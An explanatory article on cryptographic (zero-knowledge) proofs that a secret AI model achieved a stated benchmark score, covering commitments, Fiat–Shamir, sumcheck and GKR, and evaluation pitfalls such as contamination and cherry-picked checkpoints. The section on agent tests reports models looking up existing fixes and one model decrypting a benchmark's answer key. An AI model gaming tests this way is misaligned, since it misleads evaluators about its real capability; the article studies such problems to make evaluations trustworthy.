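# Cryptographic proofs of AI model performance that keep the weights secret

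## What has to be proved, and the cryptography it uses

A cryptographic proof of model performance is a file that lets an outsider check how well an AI model did on a test while the developer keeps the model secret. It draws on protocols that computer scientists began designing in the 1980s, which let one party convince another that a long calculation came out as stated. Applying these protocols to machine learning is called zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML. The field is young. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 representative studies published between June 2017 and August 2025.

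Such proofs are needed because outsiders often have to take a developer's reported results on trust. A company might announce that its new model answers 90% of the questions on some benchmark, a standard set of test questions with known answers. Anyone with enough computers can rerun the benchmark if the model can be downloaded, but not if it is closed, as most of the strongest models are. The top four models in a ranking of 1 September 2026, which appears in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), are all closed. Outsiders can send the questions to the company's online service, but they cannot tell which model replies, and the company may also report scores for a model it has not released. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dishonest developer could invent the outputs. A developer could also earn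 the score honestly with an expensive model and then serve customers a cheaper one.

### The five links of a capability claim

A capability claim is a statement that a particular model reaches a given level on a given test. It depends on five links, and if any of them breaks, the score is worthless.

1. One fixed model took the whole test. The developer did not use one model for the mathematics and another for the programming, or change the model halfway.
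2. The test was fixed as well. Nobody dropped the questions that went badly.
3. Every answer came from that model, with no help from a person or a larger model.
4. The scoring followed the stated rule, from the mark for each answer to the final average.
5. The score means what readers take it to mean. A 90% on a programming test, say, reflects skill at programming and not a memory of the answers.

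Cryptography can secure the first four links because they concern data and calculations. The meaning of a score also depends on judgement about the test, which cryptography can help with but not replace. For instance, it can make the developer commit to a model before anyone reveals the questions.

### What a language model computes

A language model is a very large formula. Its constants, called weights, usually number in the billions. The developer finds them by training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The input is text, which a small program cuts into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. A forward pass is one run of the formula over the tokens so far. It mostly multiplies big tables of numbers, with a few other functions in between, and ends with one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores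 into probabilities, giving a token with score zᵢ the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If there were only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%.

A forward pass gives only the next token. The software appends that token to the text and runs another forward pass, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. In South and colleagues' system, each pass needs its own proof.

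The next token depends on how the software chooses it as well as on the weights. Under greedy choice, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question gives the same answer as long as the arithmetic is exact. Under random choice, it draws a token according to the probabilities, so a developer can draw several answers in private and keep the best. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, a developer who draws ten answers will have a correct one with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and every forward pass behind that answer will be genuine. A claim therefore has to specify greedy choice or fix the random numbers too.

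Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Some of their layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, has 47 billion weights and uses about 13 billion per token, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Its router picks two experts out of eight. If the shared part has s billion weights and each expert has e billion, then s + 8e = 47 and s + 2e = 13, so each expert has about 5.7 billion weights and the shared part has about 1.7 billion. Newer models use a much smaller fraction of their weights. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral Large 4, launched in October, has a trillion weights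 and uses 49 billion of them at a time, which is less than 5%.

This reduces the prover's work, because it can skip the arithmetic of the experts that weren't chosen. But the developer still has to fix all trillion weights in advance, since any expert may be chosen. The proof also has to cover the router, or a dishonest developer could pick whichever experts happened to give the right answer.

### Fixing data without showing it

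The basic tool is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, gives the example of Alice, who publishes the hash of a password and can later identify herself as the person who knows the password. Some different inputs have the same hash, but finding such a pair for a good 256-bit hash function takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, too many for any computer.

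A developer who publishes a hash of the weights has made a commitment, a short public value that fixes hidden data. Thaler compares a commitment to a locked box that the sender hands over while keeping the key. The commitment is binding if the sender cannot change the contents afterwards, and hiding if the receiver cannot see them. A hash alone binds well but may not hide the weights well. For example, a rival who suspects that a company's secret model is a copy of a downloadable one could hash the downloadable model and check whether the two hashes match. The usual remedy is to mix a secret random number into the data before hashing.

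The owner of the data often wants to open one item without opening the rest, and a Merkle tree makes this possible. The owner hashes neighbouring items in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, is the commitment. Thaler's worked example commits to the 16 letters of "acommittedstring". To show that the twelfth letter is *t*, the owner sends the *t*, its neighbour *s*, and three hashes that cover the other letters. The receiver hashes upwards four times and compares the result with the published root. To pass off a different letter, the owner would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The number of hashes the owner must send grows very slowly with the data, so someone who has committed to 10,000 secret test questions can open one by sending about 14 hashes with it.

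### Random questions

In a proof system, the prover makes a claim and proves it, and the verifier checks the proof. Here the developer is the prover, and the verifier may be a customer, a regulator or a competitor. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, so a developer whose committed model scored 90% can produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with negligible probability, however the prover tries to cheat. If the model scored 70%, the developer should not be able to prove that it scored 90%.

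A verifier can do this with less work than rerunning the whole test by asking random questions. Thaler introduces the idea with an example in which nobody cheats. Alice and Bob each hold a file of n characters and want to know whether the files are the same. Alice treats her characters as the coefficients of a polynomial, a(r) = a₁ + a₂r + … + aₙrⁿ⁻¹, and does all arithmetic modulo a large prime p. She picks a random r and sends Bob r and a(r). Bob computes b(r) from his own file in the same way and concludes that the files are the same if b(r) equals a(r). He is always right when the files match. If they differ in even one character, the polynomials differ too, and two different polynomials of degree at most n − 1 can agree at no more than n − 1 of the p possible points. Bob is therefore wrong with probability at most (n − 1)/p. For files of a million characters and a prime near 10¹⁸, that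 is less than one in a trillion.

Proof systems for language models use this fact to catch provers who cheat. They turn the weights and the steps of a forward pass into polynomials, and the verifier tests the required relations between them at random points. The test works only if the prover can't predict those points. If Bob told Alice in advance which r he would use, she could easily prepare a false file whose polynomial takes the right value at r.

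### Questions from a hash

A proof based on questions and answers works well between two parties in contact with each other, but poorly for a public claim. Someone who reads the transcript later cannot tell whether the verifier chose the questions at random or agreed on them with the prover beforehand, so each new verifier would have to question the prover again.

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do without the live verifier. The prover computes each question by hashing the claim together with everything in the proof so far. A good hash function behaves much like a random one, so the prover cannot predict a question before fixing the previous answer, and changing that answer changes the question. The finished proof is one file that anyone can check at any time by recomputing the hashes.

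If the prover hashed only the round number (1, 2, 3 and so on), the questions would look random enough, but the prover could compute them all at the start and fit the answers to them. Leaving the claim out of the hash is a subtler mistake, which Thaler reports in several widely used systems. Even a correct version is less secure than a live verifier, because a cheat can retry in private. A 2⁻⁶⁰ chance of success per attempt may be small enough against a live verifier, but with a hash in the verifier's place, the cheat needs only about 2⁶⁰ hash computations. In 2020, almost 2⁶⁴ such computations cost $45,000. The usual recommendation is therefore that forging such a proof should take at least 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps.

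A proof that someone with enough computing power could forge is strictly called an argument, and nearly all practical systems use arguments. Their soundness depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. Verifiable inference is a wider term for any method that gives evidence that a stated model produced a stated output, including methods that rely on other kinds of trust. For example, trusted hardware uses chips that sign a statement of which code and data they ran, so the verifier has to trust the chip's maker.

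### Zero knowledge and short proofs

A developer could prove a score by publishing the weights, but a closed developer will not do that. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true. The US standards agency NIST gives the example of a cryptographic key whose public part is a large number N and whose secret part is a pair of primes with product N. The owner proves that N is a valid key without revealing the primes. Cryptographers call the secret part the witness, and for a claim about a model's capability, the witness is the weights.

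The protection covers only the witness. Everything in the statement is public, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes public the model's architecture, the test sequences and the claimed result.

The proof must also show that the prover has the weights, not merely that they exist. There are far more possible sets of weights than hashes, so for almost any published hash, there is presumably some set of weights that has that hash and scores very well. Proving that such weights exist would not show that the prover has them. The proof should instead establish that the prover *knows* weights W such that W has the published hash and the model with weights W reaches the stated score on the stated test.

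The last property is succinctness, which means the proof is short and quick to check even when the computation is long. The prover does almost all the computing. In 2024, South and colleagues proved one output of a tiny language model with 250,000 weights. The proof took 2,781 seconds to make and 2.7 seconds to check, and was 0.7 megabytes in size.

A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) combines all this. "Non-interactive" means that the proof is a single message, which the Fiat–Shamir method can produce. A developer could post the proof next to a benchmark score, and a reader could check it on an ordinary computer without contacting the developer.

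### Proofs for ordinary programs

To prove a computation with a zkSNARK, someone must first rewrite it as a system of equations. Doing this by hand takes expertise and is error-prone. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) removes the need for this manual work by proving that an ordinary program ran correctly on hidden inputs.

The developer writes the program, usually in Rust, and an ordinary compiler translates it into instructions for a simple processor. The zkVM runs these instructions and records the contents of registers and memory at every step in a long table. It then encodes the table as polynomial equations. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains that these all come to zero only if each step obeyed the processor's rules. The zkVM makes the proof from these equations. The verifier checks the proof against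 the public inputs and outputs and an identifier of the compiled program, and never sees the table. Google used a zkVM called SP1 in this way to back its estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break common cryptography. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, others could verify the estimates while the company withheld the quantum circuits.

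For a capability claim, a zkVM is well suited to the scoring program, which compares hidden answers with a key and reports only the total. It is less suited to the forward passes, because the computation needed for a proof grows with the number of instructions, and SP1 has no instructions for floating-point numbers, the format in which language models normally calculate. Systems such as Liang and colleagues' therefore build the equations for a language model directly.

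### A correct computation and a true result

A valid proof establishes that a certain calculation gave a certain output, but not that the output is true of anything else. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) gives an example. One SP1 application edits a signed photograph and proves that the published picture is the original with the listed edits. For the study, an AI agent wrote a small patch meant to speed up the brightness control. The patch's source code is correct, but the compiler that comes with version 4 of SP1 has a bug, and for one setting the compiled program returns the original pixels instead of darkened ones. SP1 would prove the wrong image, and a verifier would accept the proof. The proof system is working correctly here, since the compiled program did return those pixels.

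A capability claim can go wrong in the same way. If the answer key contains errors, the proof shows that the model agrees with a faulty key. If the developer trained the model on the benchmark questions, the proof establishes a high score that mostly reflects memorization. South and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to game the benchmark would pass every check in their system and still be a bad model.

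The order of the steps can help prevent gaming. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the auditor first announces how the scoring will work, and the trainer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test sequences only after that, so the trainer cannot fit the weights to them. This works best if the questions are new, because old ones may well be in the model's training data. If the auditor picks narrow or easy questions, the proof will still be sound, but the score will be uninformative.

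## Writing the claim and fixing the order of steps

Before a developer can prove that a model scores 80% on a test, someone has to write the claim precisely enough for a program to check. The parties then have to act in an order that prevents the developer from changing anything to its advantage after seeing the questions. A full benchmark proof takes seven steps.

1. The developer and the verifier agree on the model's architecture (the formula without its weights) and on the scoring rule. The rule covers the wording of the prompts, the way the software chooses tokens, the maximum length of an answer and the marking.
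2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. The verifier reveals the test, along with any random numbers the model will use.
4. The developer runs the model on every question.
5. The developer proves that each answer came from the committed weights.
6. The developer proves that the scoring rule, applied to those answers, gives the stated total.
7. The developer publishes the statement, the total and the proof.

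Swapping steps 2 and 3 does the most damage, because the developer could then train the model on the questions before committing to it. Requiring the commitment to come first is called commit-then-challenge.

If the scoring rule is chosen after the run, the developer can pick whichever rule gives the highest score. Small details of a scoring program can change the result a lot. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that a widely used program scored a mathematics test's own reference solutions at only about 70%. After they worked with the program's developers on a fix, the same solutions scored 100%. Running the reference answers through the scorer during step 1 would catch a fault like this before anyone had a reason to keep it.

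Rounding is easier to overlook. Current systems prove results about a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and the rounding settings affect its answers. South and colleagues recommend adjusting these settings on the test set to make sure the rounded model still performs well before the compute-heavy proving begins. This is sensible engineering, but it lets the developer tune the model after seeing the test data. Under commit-then-challenge, the developer has to fix the rounding settings in step 2, along with the weights.

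Timing matters less for the later steps. Step 5 can follow step 4 by hours or weeks, as long as the developer keeps a record of the inputs and outputs. However, step 6 is worthless without step 5, because a proof of the total alone shows only that the developer added up the marks correctly, not that the model produced the answers.

The cryptography doesn't force a developer to reach step 7. After a bad result, the developer can stay silent, commit to another model and find another verifier. The commitment in step 2 should therefore be public and state when the result is due, and readers should treat a missing result as a failure.

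### The first general design

Before 2024, researchers mostly mentioned proofs of accuracy as a possible use of systems built for one kind of model. South and colleagues built a system that handles many kinds. It takes a model in ONNX, a standard file format, and turns each operation into equations. This produces a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. The developer runs the model on the test in the usual way, then makes a separate proof for each output. Every proof contains the hash of the weights, so a reader can see that the same model produced all the outputs.

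The developer then has to bundle the proofs into what South and colleagues call an attestation. Putting them all in one compressed file takes the least computation. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the bundle for the whole test set is under 100 megabytes. Readers can calculate any performance measure from it and might find, for instance, that a face-recognition model with good average performance does badly on some groups of people. But a competitor can use the published outputs to train a copy of the model.

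A developer can add one more proof showing that all the single proofs are valid. In its plain form, this still reveals every output, and South and colleagues think it is worthwhile mainly on blockchains. A secretive developer would want a custom version that also compares the outputs with the answer key and releases only the accuracy. This version takes more computing, the developer has to adapt it to each type of test, and someone has to audit the scoring code.

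South and colleagues tried the system on eight models, five of which appear here.

| Model | Weights | Time per proof | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

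The number of weights is a poor guide to proving time. The language model has a quarter as many weights as the image generator, but it performs about four times as many operations and took twenty times as long to prove. Memory was the tighter limit, because the prover's machine has to hold the proving key in memory.

Because each nanoGPT proof covers one token, a test of 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about 16 days on one machine. If each answer were 500 tokens long, the test would take 22 years, although many machines could share the work. South and colleagues ran nanoGPT on a sample of HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short programs. They note that keeping those programs secret would be much harder, because the proof would also have to cover the order of the tokens and the execution of each program.

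### zkLLMPoT

zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues, October 2026) handles far larger models. The auditor supplies a text, and the proof shows how well the committed model predicts it, so the model doesn't need to generate answers. The measure is the loss, the sum of −ln p over the tokens that count, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If three tokens count and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8), or about 2.3. A lower loss means better prediction. Because the text already exists, one forward pass covers all of it.

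The auditor first chooses the measure and an acceptance band, the range of values that will pass. The trainer turns the architecture and the measure into a fixed set of equations, then commits to the weights. After receiving the text, the trainer computes the loss and commits to the intermediate results of every layer. The proof then works backwards from the loss, reducing a claim about each layer's output to one claim about its input and one about its weights. The auditor checks the weight claims against the commitment and the last input claim against the text. It accepts if every check passes and the loss falls inside the band.

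Setting the band takes some experience with the task. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on biomedical text reduced a model's average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An upper limit of 1.1 would separate those two models, but a new subject would need its own trial runs. Nobody can work out from a loss of 0.99 how many questions a model would get right on a benchmark exam. The auditor may choose a different final measure, but the paper's examples are mostly losses and differences between losses.

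Liang and colleagues report that one Nvidia A100 graphics processor takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce a proof for a 512-token text with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds with a model of 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 mebibytes. The trainer also commits to the weights once per model, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and roughly half an hour for the largest. At 131 seconds per text, proofs for 500 texts would take about 18 hours for the largest model.

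Nobody timed a complete proof of a real model, though. Liang and colleagues timed each operation separately, using made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and added up the times according to how often each model uses each operation. They estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. The total covers the matrix multiplications, attention, softmax, normalization and activation functions, which make up most of a forward pass. The paper's catalogue of operations does not include the loss or rotary position embeddings, which Llama and Qwen models use to track word order.

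It is also unclear how much of the secrecy the prototype provides. According to the introduction, the prototype joins all the operations into one proof and includes the random masking that makes a proof zero-knowledge. An appendix explains the masking, which adds a random term to each row of the committed weights and an extra committed polynomial to each part of the proof. But the description of the software lists neither feature, and the experiments don't report the time each one takes. The timings are best read as an estimate for the main operations, and a complete zero-knowledge proof would take longer.

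### Public, new and secret tests

Commit-then-challenge gives little protection with a public test, because the model may already have learned the answers in training, a problem known as contamination.

To study contamination, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models, with 34 to 344 million weights, on text that deliberately included between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 mathematics problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the scores fell back to almost zero. Models this small can barely do mathematics, so their gains came entirely from memorization. A large model's score would reflect both memorization and skill, and the two would be harder to separate.

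Choosing answers greedily stops the developer from picking among several answers, but in the same experiments it also made models most likely to reproduce memorized solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to ordinary random choice, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for models with little contamination. A verifier that has to use an old test could ask for random choice and supply the random numbers itself in step 3.

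Contamination also affects the strongest models. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 real software faults for a model to repair, and the best score on it had reached 80.9% by early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three models it checked, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test. To rule out contamination cryptographically, a developer would need to prove facts about the training data, which is a much larger job.

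A public test takes the least work, since anyone can inspect the questions and the answer key, but readers have to trust that the model wasn't trained on them. Revealing the test only after the commitment removes most of that problem, but it requires new questions every time because the developer can train its next model on the old ones. The verifier also has to keep the questions from leaking before step 2. It can publish a hash of the test in advance to prove that it didn't change the questions later, but a hash can't prove that the verifier didn't pass them to the developer.

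The questions also have to be new. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two models a question and vote for the better reply. It found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. Training a model on past questions and votes from the site raised its win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. A developer who knows the style of the coming questions can therefore raise a model's score substantially without seeing any of them.

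Some tests must stay secret from the developer even while the model takes them, because they are expensive to write or contain dangerous material. A zero-knowledge proof can't keep them secret on its own, because the prover needs the questions to run the model. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares the alternatives by whom the parties have to trust. The test's owner can trust the developer not to keep the questions, the developer can trust the owner with the weights, or both can trust a third party. If none of these options is acceptable, they can use trusted hardware or secure multiparty computation, in which two computers exchange encrypted messages and learn only the result.

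These two differ greatly in speed. For Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, Rajore and colleagues measured 0.053 seconds per question on an ordinary machine, 0.054 seconds in trusted hardware and 12.3 seconds with multiparty computation. Multiparty computation also sent about 199 terabytes between the computers for 5,153 questions. The version they used assumes both sides run the agreed program honestly, so it keeps the data private but does not stop a developer from entering a different model.

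In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used trusted hardware to run Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions that no model had processed before. Each side checked a signed description of the software on the machine, then sent in its own data in encrypted form. The developer's code was also secret and might have copied the questions out. To prevent this, they planned to let the hidden parts of the code call only approved functions, none of which can send data elsewhere. Rewriting the Gemini code to do this proved too much work, so the evaluator accepted code that it could not fully inspect. Google also owned the cloud service and ran the service that checked the machine's signature, so someone who distrusts Google would still have to rely on it at several points.

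Keeping the test secret also prevents outsiders from judging its questions. South and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of the test together with proofs of some facts about it. This could establish how many questions the test has, but hardly whether they are good.

### Chance and selection

A proof can make the score on 500 particular questions certain, but it does not show how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. If the 500 are a random sample, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/500). For a score of 80%, this is 1.79 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points. The model's true accuracy could therefore easily be 77% or 83%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions and about four times as much proving.

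Reporting only the best of several scores adds an upward bias. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), each with a true level of 80%, and reports only the highest score. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The expected score is therefore 80 + 1.87 × 1.79, or about 83.3%, even though all the checkpoints are equally good. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail the same questions, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the expected gain falls from 3.3 points to about 2.4.

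Developers do select in this way. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, and the site let some companies publish only the score they preferred. The researchers also entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers recommend that the site publish the score of every submitted model and not allow scores to be withdrawn.

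Commitments could enforce a rule like that. The developer would publish a separate commitment for each of the 20 checkpoints before the verifier reveals the test, and would then have to prove a score for every checkpoint. Readers would see an average near 80% and could judge the 83.3% in that light. If the developer wants to advertise only its best checkpoint, the verifier can reveal a second set of new questions for that checkpoint, on which its expected score drops back to 80%. The number of checkpoints has to be public, because a single Merkle root could cover 20 models or 2,000. Verifiers would also need a shared register of commitments, or the developer could start a new list with each verifier.

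None of this helps with a public test. The developer can try a thousand checkpoints in private and commit only to the winner.

### Tests with tools and graders

Many current tests are for agents, models that work through a long, multi-step task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic separates several parts of such a test. The evaluation harness is the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and records what happens. The transcript is the complete record of one attempt. The outcome is the final state, such as whether a flight booking exists in the database, regardless of what the model reported. A grader is the logic that scores the attempt. In step 1, a capability claim has to fix the harness, the grader, and the limits on time, tokens and attempts. The proof has to connect the transcript to the outcome.

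The claim should also state the number of runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they counted. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with greedy decoding, because ordinary computer arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable and a small difference early in a long task can change what an agent does later. A developer allowed to choose its best run would have the same advantage as one choosing among checkpoints.

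The claim also needs a rule for tasks that fail to run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of technical issues. A score of 80% on 477 problems becomes 76.3% if the missing 23 count as failures.

What the agent can access during the test may matter more than any of this. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, examined attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of its successful attempts, Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the project's history and restricted internet access, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor competes with other model developers, but its own model's score fell even further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 also recognized a test it was taking and decrypted the answer key, according to OECD's *Claude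 Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). The statement therefore has to list the files, the network access and the machine's starting state.

Tool replies are a problem for the proof because the model's weights do not determine them. If the tool is a program that runs code, a zkVM can prove its output. But a web page comes from outside the computation, so a dishonest developer could invent one that contains the answer. The proof then needs a signature from the website or trusted hardware, or the verifier has to run the tools.

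The grader can be wrong even when everything else is right. After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some graders reject correct repairs, and others pass incomplete ones.

When the grader is itself a language model, its marks depend on its weights, prompt and choice of tokens, so the claim has to fix all three. If the grader is a downloadable model and the answers are public, the verifier can run it again. If the answers are secret, the developer has to prove the grader's forward passes as well as the model's, and proving a large grader's passes could take more computation than proving those of the model it marks. A developer who knows the grader in advance can also train a model to produce answers that the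 grader scores highly. The verifier can prevent this by publishing a hash of the grader's weights and prompt before step 2 and revealing them with the test.

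## Proving that a hidden model gave an answer

Most of the work in a benchmark proof goes into showing that each answer came from the committed weights. For each answer, the prover must show that it knows weights that match the commitment and produce that answer from the prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes other uses for such proofs, such as letting a customer check that a routing service had not secretly substituted a cheaper model.

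The developer rounds the model's numbers to integers and treats them as elements of a finite field, a number system that suits proofs. It then writes every layer as equations between those numbers and commits to the weights and some of the intermediate values. The verifier tests random combinations of the equations, which takes far less work than testing each one.

### Whole numbers

Chips round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the results change with the software and with the number of requests the chip handles together, and that one changed token changes every later one. The Sable system proves that an answer came from a Qwen model, whose weights are public. A secret model would need one last step that Sable lacks, but the rest of the construction would be the same.

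A proof needs a version of the model with exactly one correct output for each input. In Sable, each weight is an integer between −127 and 127 times a power of two, called the unit. With a unit of 1/128, the weight 0.37 becomes 47, because 0.37 × 128 = 47.36. All the weights in a column share a unit, so the chip can multiply and add the integers exactly and apply the unit at the end. Fixed rules then round the result back into a smaller range. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, so a score proved this way applies only to the integer model.

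The finite field consists of the numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, with addition and multiplication modulo p. The number −3 becomes p − 3. Division works too, because every number except 0 has an inverse. Modulo 101, for instance, 8 × 38 = 304 = 3 × 101 + 1, so dividing by 8 means multiplying by 38. Sable's prime is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion, which is small enough for fast arithmetic on a graphics processor.

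To prove a long answer, Sable proves a single forward pass instead of one for every token. The scores at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so once the answer exists, the prover can feed in the prompt and the answer together and get all the scores in one pass.

### A random check of a matrix product

Multiplying matrices makes up most of a forward pass. Suppose A holds the input to a layer, with one row per token, B holds the layer's weights, and the prover claims that their product is C:

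A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier can test this without multiplying A by B. It picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and computes Br = (17, 23), then A(Br) = (63, 143). It then computes Cr, which is also (63, 143), so the product passes. If the prover had written 51 in place of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail.

The vector has to be random. With r = (1, 0), the verifier would have checked only the first column of C and missed the error in the second. When C is wrong and the vector's entries are drawn at random from the field, the check misses the error with probability at most 1/p. The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. For two 5,120 × 5,120 matrices, ordinary matrix multiplication takes 134 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 79 million.

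However, the verifier needs all three matrices for the check, and B is secret. A and C are too large to send for every layer and would reveal a lot about the weights. The sumcheck protocol avoids both problems.

### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck replaces a claim about a long sum with a claim about the value of a polynomial at one random point. To use it, the prover turns each table of numbers into a polynomial. The entries of B become B(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the row and x₂ the column, both counted from 0. For example, B(1, 0) = 7 is the first entry of the second row. A larger table needs more variables, one for each binary digit of an entry's position.

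Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial h with m variables has the total

H = Σ h(b₁, …, bₘ), where each bᵢ takes the values 0 and 1.

In the first round, the prover leaves the first variable open, adds up over all the others and sends the resulting polynomial:

q₁(z) = Σ h(z, b₂, …, bₘ)

The verifier checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = H and replies with a random number r₁. The prover must then show that the sum with the first variable set to r₁ equals q₁(r₁). This sum has one fewer variable, and the prover and verifier repeat the same steps on it in the second round. After m rounds, only a claim about the single value h(r₁, …, rₘ) remains.

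The entries of B add up to 26, so take h = B and H = 26. The prover sends q₁(z) = (5 + 2z) + (6 + 2z) = 11 + 4z. The verifier checks that 11 + 15 = 26 and picks r₁ = 3, so the new claimed sum is q₁(3) = 23. The prover sends q₂(z) = B(3, z) = 11 + z, and the verifier checks that 11 + 12 = 23. The verifier then picks r₂ = 4. The last claim is that B(3, 4) = 15, which is true because 5 + 6 + 4 = 15.

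A prover who claimed a total of 27 would have to send a different polynomial in the first round, such as 11 + 5z. At z = 3 this gives 26 instead of 23, so the prover starts the second round with another false claim. The prover can escape detection only if the false and true polynomials agree at one of the verifier's random numbers. For polynomials of degree d, the probability of this is at most d/|F| in each round, where |F| is the size of the field from which the verifier draws. Sable uses an enlarged field with about 2¹²⁴ elements for these draws. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

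For the matrix product, the verifier picks a random row and column, say 2 and 3. These positions don't exist in a 2 × 2 matrix, but the polynomials have values there. The polynomial for C is 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij, which equals 100 at i = 2 and j = 3. If C is the true product, then 100 must equal the sum of A(2, k) × B(k, 3) over k = 0 and 1. Here A(2, k) = 5 + k and B(k, 3) = 8 + 2k, so the prover sends (5 + z)(8 + 2z) = 40 + 18z + 2z². The verifier checks that the values at z = 0 and z = 1 add up to 100, which they do (40 + 60), and then picks z = 4, where the polynomial equals 144. To check that value, it needs only A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, whose product is 144. If C had contained 51 in place of 50, its polynomial would have given 106 instead of 100, and the prover would have needed a false polynomial to match.

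This one calculation tests all four entries of C. The only number the verifier needs from the weights is 16.

### From the answer back to the weights

The GKR protocol, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008, joins such steps into a proof for a whole network. It starts with a claim about the last layer's output at a random point. Sumcheck turns this into one claim about the layer's input and another about its weights. The input is the previous layer's output, so the same step repeats back to the prompt, which the verifier knows. Peng and colleagues observe that many zkML systems use sumcheck or GKR because neural networks are layered in this way.

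In its general form, GKR treats a layer as a set of single additions and multiplications. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, number the layers from the output backwards. With the terms for the weights left out, their equation for layer i is

Vᵢ(z) = Σ add(z, b) · Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Σ mult(z, b, c) · Vᵢ₊₁(b) · Vᵢ₊₁(c).

Vᵢ(z) is the value at position z of layer i. The function add(z, b) equals 1 if the value at b is an input to an addition at z, and 0 otherwise. The function mult does the same for pairs of values that the layer multiplies. Sumcheck leaves two claims about layer i + 1, and a random combination merges them into one before the next step.

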